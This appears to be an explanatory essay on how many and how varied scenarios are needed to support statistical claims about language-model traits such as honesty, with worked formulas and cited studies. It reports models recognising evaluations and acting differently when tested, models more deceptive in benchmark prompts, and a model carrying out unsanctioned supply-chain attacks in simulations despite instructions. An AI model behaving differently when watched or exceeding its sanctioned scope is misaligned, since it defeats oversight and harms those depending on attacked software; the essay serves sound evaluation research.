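*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at recognizing tests, so a comparison of a small model with a large one may mix a difference in traits with a difference in recognition. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models were more deceptive in benchmark-style prompts than in natural ones, and the gap grew with model size. The tests made those models look worse, so the bias does not always make models look better.

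The newest models show substantial awareness of being tested. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report published with the model, calls the model's rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". For the earlier Mythos Preview, *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that internal evidence suggested the model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of behavioural audit transcripts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

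It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison can't detect recognition that a model doesn't express. If the models also recognized the test when they didn't say so, the two groups of responses would look alike even if recognition had a large effect.

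Researchers can also change a model's internal activity to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack.

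## How many scenarios, and how varied, does a trait claim about a language model need?

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model tells the truth when a user pushes for a more convenient answer. A few dozen scenarios can reveal a common fault. Estimating an average, such as an honesty score of 0.80, or comparing the model's honesty with a competitor's usually takes a few hundred. Showing that a fault is rare, for example that the model almost never lies about a safety risk, can take thousands.

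### Estimating one model's average

Suppose a grader scores each response from 0 for dishonest to 1 for honest. The scores vary because some scenarios tempt the model more than others, and because the model answers the same scenario differently on different runs. If researchers use n scenarios and run each one m times, the standard error of the model's average score is

standard error = √[σ²(scenario)/n + σ²(run)/(n × m)]

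Here σ²(scenario) is the variance between the scenarios' long-run averages, and σ²(run) is the variance between runs of the same scenario. The standard error is the typical distance between the researchers' average and the average over every scenario of that kind. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error.

The table uses standard deviations of 0.20 between scenarios and 0.25 between runs.

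| Design | Total runs | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 100 runs | 100 | 0.20 | ±0.40 |
| 10 scenarios, 10 runs each | 100 | 0.07 | ±0.13 |
| 50 scenarios, 2 runs each | 100 | 0.04 | ±0.07 |
| 100 scenarios, 1 run each | 100 | 0.03 | ±0.06 |
| 158 scenarios, 1 run each | 158 | 0.03 | ±0.05 |

A researcher who ran one scenario 100 times could easily miss the problem, because the runs would agree well with one another and a margin calculated from them alone would be ±0.05. That margin is right for the model's honesty in that scenario, but the margin for its honesty in general is ±0.40. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) reports separate errors for a fixed set of prompts and for generalizing to new prompts.

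Much of this arithmetic entered language-model testing through Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats the questions in a test as random draws from an imaginary, infinite "super-population". In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, running every question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Running each four times cuts it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repeated runs can help even less in real tests. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching ability that ran 1,000 tasks three times each, differences between tasks accounted for 85% to 92% of the variance.

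Repeating each scenario is still worthwhile if scenarios are expensive to write and check. If one scenario costs as much as ten runs, the cheapest way to reach a margin of ±0.05 in the example is to run 86 scenarios four times each, which costs about 30% less than running 158 scenarios once each.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the runs agree, but Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. A model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time, for instance, will then always get it right. This removes the noise between runs, but in Miller's example it also triples the variance between questions, so the average is no more precise than with one run of each question at the original temperature.

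Researchers also need to check that repeated runs produce new responses. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a study in which 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as stored copies of earlier responses, which would have made the language-model graders look perfectly consistent.

### Comparing two models

Two models should face the same scenarios, because then neither can score higher just by getting easier ones. Researchers subtract one model's score from the other's in each scenario and average the differences. If both models have the variances given above, the standard error of the average difference is

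standard error = √[(2σ²(scenario)(1 − r) + 2σ²(run)/m) / n]

where r is the correlation between the two models' long-run averages across scenarios. With different scenarios for each model, r is zero. With the same scenarios it is usually positive, because models tend to find the same scenarios difficult.

The next table shows how many scenarios each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between models at the 5% significance level. It assumes that r is 0.5 when the models share scenarios.

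| Runs per scenario | Different scenarios | Same scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 644 | 519 |
| 10 | 291 | 165 |

Testing all the models on the same scenarios reduces the number of scenarios needed by about a fifth when each scenario is run once, and by over 40% when each is run ten times. It removes only the differences in scenario difficulty that affect all the models alike, so it helps more once repeated runs have reduced the other noise. The scenario variance that remains is individual-by-situation variance, which comes from models differing in how they respond to particular scenarios.

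Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two models takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. But he assumes that the models' scores correlate at 0.5 and mistakenly uses a variance that corresponds to a correlation of one-third. At 0.5, about 727 questions would be enough.

Comparing rates of rare behaviours takes far more prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) estimates that to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluation needs about 4,670 prompts for each model.

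Adding scenarios doesn't remove a grader's quirks, because a grader that favours one system's style will do so on every question. Anand analysed 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups) on four sets of questions. When a single grader scored the responses to questions from MT-Bench, a widely used chat test, the reliability of the systems' scores could not exceed 0.60, however many questions they answered. The limit was 0.80 when the analysis left out three graders that Anand had added as checks and kept only the six current ones.

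When graders instead chose the better of two responses, the limit rose to 0.99. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so each pair has to appear in both orders.

Even a precise comparison of a few models gives little evidence of how reliably the test ranks models in general. Two unrelated rankings of three models will be identical one time in six. With five models, unrelated rankings will correlate at 0.7 or higher about one time in nine. Any reliability coefficient also requires the variance between models, which is hard to estimate from so few. If models' averages follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for that variance from five models runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times it.

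Reliability also depends on which models are compared. In one part of *The Dice Roll Method*, average brand counts reached a reliability of 0.80 with two runs, mainly because Gemini named many brands and two other models named almost none. For Gemini's five prompts alone, reliability after five runs was 0.27. Anand likewise found that differences between systems accounted for much less of the variance when all of them were current frontier models.

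Anand therefore focuses on the smallest difference between two systems that a test can detect, which doesn't depend on the variance between systems. For the four sets of questions, this difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The median improvement Anand recovered from published papers was 0.28 points, too small for any of the four sets to detect.

### Claims about rare behaviour

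An average can hide a model's rare lies, as it can hide a dog's rare bites, so a claim that a behaviour is rare or absent needs a separate calculation. If the behaviour occurs in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Seeing no lies in 300 runs is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 1%. Kaur applies this rule to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and finds that a model that refuses every one could still comply up to 0.57% of the time.

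The formula also gives the number of runs needed to see a behaviour at least once. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack corrupts software that other software depends on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

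A tester would need 9 runs of Astra, but 47 of Sol, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. In ten runs, Sol would have a 52% chance of never attacking and so looking as safe as GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5's clean record is also hard to interpret without the number of runs. The other two percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, its true rate could be as high as 6.1%, about the same as Sol's.

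These rates apply to AISI's simulations, in which testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

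Much rarer behaviour requires many more tests. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket, reports that OpenAI's own simulations produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a tester would need about 4,800 such tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Runs of the same scenario are not independent

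The rule of three assumes independent runs, but runs of the same scenario tend to come out alike. Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect. If each scenario has m runs and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is ρ, then

effective number of runs = total runs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 30 scenarios, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, the 300 runs count as about 81 independent runs (300/3.7). More runs of those 30 scenarios could never raise the effective number above 100.

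If the language model never lies in those 300 runs, using 81 instead of 300 in the rule of three raises the upper limit on its lying rate from 1% to 3.7%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own rate. With the same correlation, the beta-binomial upper limit is about 2.3%.

The problem is worst when a model fails every time in a few situations and never elsewhere. Suppose it always lies in 1% of scenarios. A test with 300 different scenarios has a 95% chance of including at least one where the model lies. A test with 30 has only a 26% chance, and running each scenario a thousand times doesn't raise it.

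Correlations between runs can be very high. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports one condition in which two runs of the same item by a Gemma model correlated at 0.87, so the pair carried as much information as 1.07 independent runs. Different questions can form clusters too. In DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was only as informative as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

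Paraphrases of a prompt belong in the same cluster as the original. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them as a single unit, which reduced 195 prompts in one of its batteries to 75 units. According to the paper, the mistake of counting them separately is hard to spot because it shrinks the margin of error without changing the average.

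Researchers also need to state what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Testers gave the model 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. Four prompts produced a response that a grader judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, but users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

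### Choosing varied scenarios

AISI found Astra more prone to unsanctioned attacks than Sol. But OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions, in realistic browsing and office tasks. Both findings can be right because they cover different situations, so neither set of scenarios alone justifies calling one model better behaved than the other.

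A trait claim should therefore begin with a description of the situations it covers. For honesty under pressure, a researcher might list five subjects (such as medicine and personal finance), four kinds of pressure (such as flattery and a deadline) and three formats (such as a chat and a long task with tools). These make 60 combinations. Three scenarios for each would give 180, slightly more than the 158 needed for a margin of ±0.05 in the earlier example. Writing three for every combination also keeps the scenarios that are easiest to write from dominating the set.

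A large set of prompts can still be narrow. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests. The test prompts' average similarity in wording was 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real requests. The real requests came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks. But the test prompts are a poor guide to everyday use, and a clean result on them doesn't limit how high the harm rate in everyday use could be, unless the researcher can show that test results and that rate are related.

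Near-copies are a particular risk when a language model writes the scenarios, since it may produce the same angry customer with twenty names. Near-copies add little information and give one situation too much weight in the average. A researcher can look for them with a similarity measure like Kaur's and then read the closest pairs. If two scenarios differ only in names and setting, it is better to replace one or count both as a single cluster.

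Some researchers keep only the scenarios that separate models well. Anand built one set of questions this way, and differences between models accounted for 16.6% of the variance, compared with 4.1% to 4.5% for MT-Bench and another public test. Selecting scenarios this way is sensible for ranking models but not for estimating one model's average, because it removes the scenarios in which all models behave alike. A model that is honest in 98% of ordinary situations might score 60% on a set chosen to expose differences.

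Researchers should report the spread between scenarios beside the average. If a model averages 0.70 with a margin of ±0.05, and the standard deviation between scenarios is 0.20, its long-run average in a new scenario could easily be 0.50 or 0.90. The margin covers only uncertainty about the overall average. With one run per scenario, the raw standard deviation would be 0.32, because it includes run noise. Researchers need to repeat at least some scenarios to separate that noise from differences between scenarios.

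Averages for each kind of situation are also useful. A model that scores 0.95 under mild pressure and 0.45 under threats averages 0.70 if the two are equally common. Users need to know about this difference, which is an if-then pattern of the kind Mischel and Shoda described in children.

### What current tools provide

Anthropic has released two tools that automate much of this work. In Petri, one model plays the user and simulates any tools for the model under test, and a grader scores the conversation. Each scenario begins with a short description called a seed. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a first trial with 111 seeds and 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made them more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognize a test. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a later version that the company develops with an AISI team, includes more than 170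 seeds. The summary page *Petri* reports that testers of Claude Mythos Preview used a fixed set of 362 seeds and averaged the scores of graders from three companies.

With the standard deviations used earlier, an average over 111 seeds run once each would have a margin of ±0.06, and one over 362 seeds would have a margin of ±0.03. But Petri covers many behaviours, and a scenario about fraud offers little opportunity for flattery. If only ten seeds gave a model a real chance to flatter the user, the margin for flattery would be about ±0.20. If the model never flattered in those ten, its true rate of flattery could still be as high as 26%.

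Bloom, Anthropic's other tool, tests one behaviour at a time. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios, runs them and scores the conversations. Anthropic used it to test 16 models for four behaviours, including delusional sycophancy and self-preservation, with 100 conversations for each behaviour and three repetitions. The main measure was the share of conversations that scored at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour.

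With 100 independent conversations, a rate near 50% has a margin of about ±10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish most of the models at the extremes but not models with similar rates. Anthropic's error bars show the standard deviation across the three repetitions. With only three values, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

Bloom normally generates new scenarios for every run, so developers can't simply train a model on a published list. It also has a setting for how diverse the scenarios should be, and it scores the finished set for diversity. But if two models are tested on different scenarios, their results can't be paired, so it's better to generate one set and use it for both. Petri's fixed seeds make this easy, but a public set is more likely to end up in a model's training data.

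Anthropic also tested whether Bloom could detect known differences between models. The researchers used system prompts to give models ten unusual tendencies, then compared these models with normal ones. Bloom separated them in nine cases, and a manual check of the tenth showed that the normal model had the tendency too. Kaur calls such a comparison a positive control and argues that readers can't judge how much a clean result means without one, though almost no laboratories report how often their tests detect a fault in models known to have it.

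Claude Opus 4.1 generated the scenarios and graded the responses for all 16 models, and Claude models had the lowest rates overall. The grader's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations, which is some reassurance but doesn't rule out bias toward Claude models. Anand found that graders from different families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family. Adding graders from other companies, as the Mythos Preview testers did, would be a better check for this bias than adding more scenarios.

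Anthropic found that the rates Bloom measured changed with settings such as conversation length, while the ranking of models stayed largely the same. In its study of self-preferential bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four models under every setting. These results support a claim about which of the four is least biased more than a claim about how often any of them shows the bias.

Reporting generally lags behind these tools. Anand's audit of 628 papers found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once, and only 46% to 67% reported any uncertainty. Kaur examined nine public reports on frontier models and found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful responses and trials.

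Other recent work aims to use fewer runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps running where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, reports that this removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in an evaluation with 200 items and ten runs of each. Arviv and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, cut computing costs by 80% in one case by accepting a confidence interval 2.5 points wide. The AISI method still covers every item, so it mostly saves repeated runs, which add the least information about a general trait. Stopping early is risky when the claim is that a behaviour never occurs, because a scenario with three clean runs could still fail on the fiftieth.

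### Is there a population to sample from?

All these margins of error assume that the scenarios are a sample from a larger population. Nobody has a list of all the situations in which a model might be honest, so researchers can't draw scenarios from one the way a pollster draws names from an electoral roll. Miller's super-population is explicitly hypothetical. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, acknowledges that its intervals assume its 225 short stories are a representative sample of relevant scenarios. After exchanging safety tests with OpenAI, Anthropic wrote that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom".

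This is a serious objection to any single, unqualified figure. Suppose a model is honest in 95% of ordinary conversations and 60% of those where the user applies pressure. Its average is 91.5% if a tenth of the scenarios involve pressure and 77.5% if half do. Which mixture is right depends on what the figure will be used for.

Records of real use are the closest thing to a natural population of scenarios, and they suit claims about ordinary behaviour. But they change as products and users change, and they contain few of the high-stakes situations that safety researchers care about most. For those situations, researchers have to define the population in writing. Two teams can check the definition by independently writing scenarios from it. If the model's average scores on the two sets differ by more than sampling error would explain, the definition is too loose to support a numerical estimate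 of the trait.

If model A is more honest than model B in every category of scenario, it is more honest on average for any mixture of those categories. But when the models' order changes between categories, as it did between AISI's simulations and OpenAI's office tasks, the result depends on the mixture and can't support a general claim.

### A practical procedure

A team can begin by listing the situations its claim covers and running a pilot across them, for example with 30 scenarios run five times each. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that the pilot vary whatever will vary in real use, which may include the prompt's wording. If a model grades the responses, the team should try more than one grader. If the claim is about how models differ, the pilot should also include several models.

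The team can then estimate the two variances. The run variance is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. The scenario variance is

σ²(scenario) = variance of the scenario averages − σ²(run)/m

The subtraction is necessary because an average of five runs still contains run noise. If the scenario averages have a variance of 0.0525 and the run variance is 0.0625, the scenario variance is 0.0525 − 0.0625/5, or 0.04. The earlier table uses these values, so the team would need 158 scenarios for a margin of ±0.05.

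But a pilot of 30 scenarios gives only a rough estimate. The true standard deviation between scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.29. At the upper end the team would need about 223 scenarios, so preparing that many would be sensible. If the team also wants to claim that the model lies in fewer than 1% of cases, it will need about 300 scenarios, each run once, with no lies.

The final test should use new scenarios, preferably written by people who haven't seen the pilot results. Researchers who revise scenarios after seeing how the model responds tend to keep the ones that produce interesting behaviour, which makes the results look stronger than they will on new scenarios. The team should also decide before the test how to score the responses and what result would count against its claim.

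A second set of scenarios, written by different people from the same description, provides a further check. With 158 scenarios in each set and one run of each scenario, sampling error alone would rarely make the two averages differ by more than 0.07. If one set averages 0.80 and the other 0.68, the team should find out which situations account for the gap before it calls the model honest.
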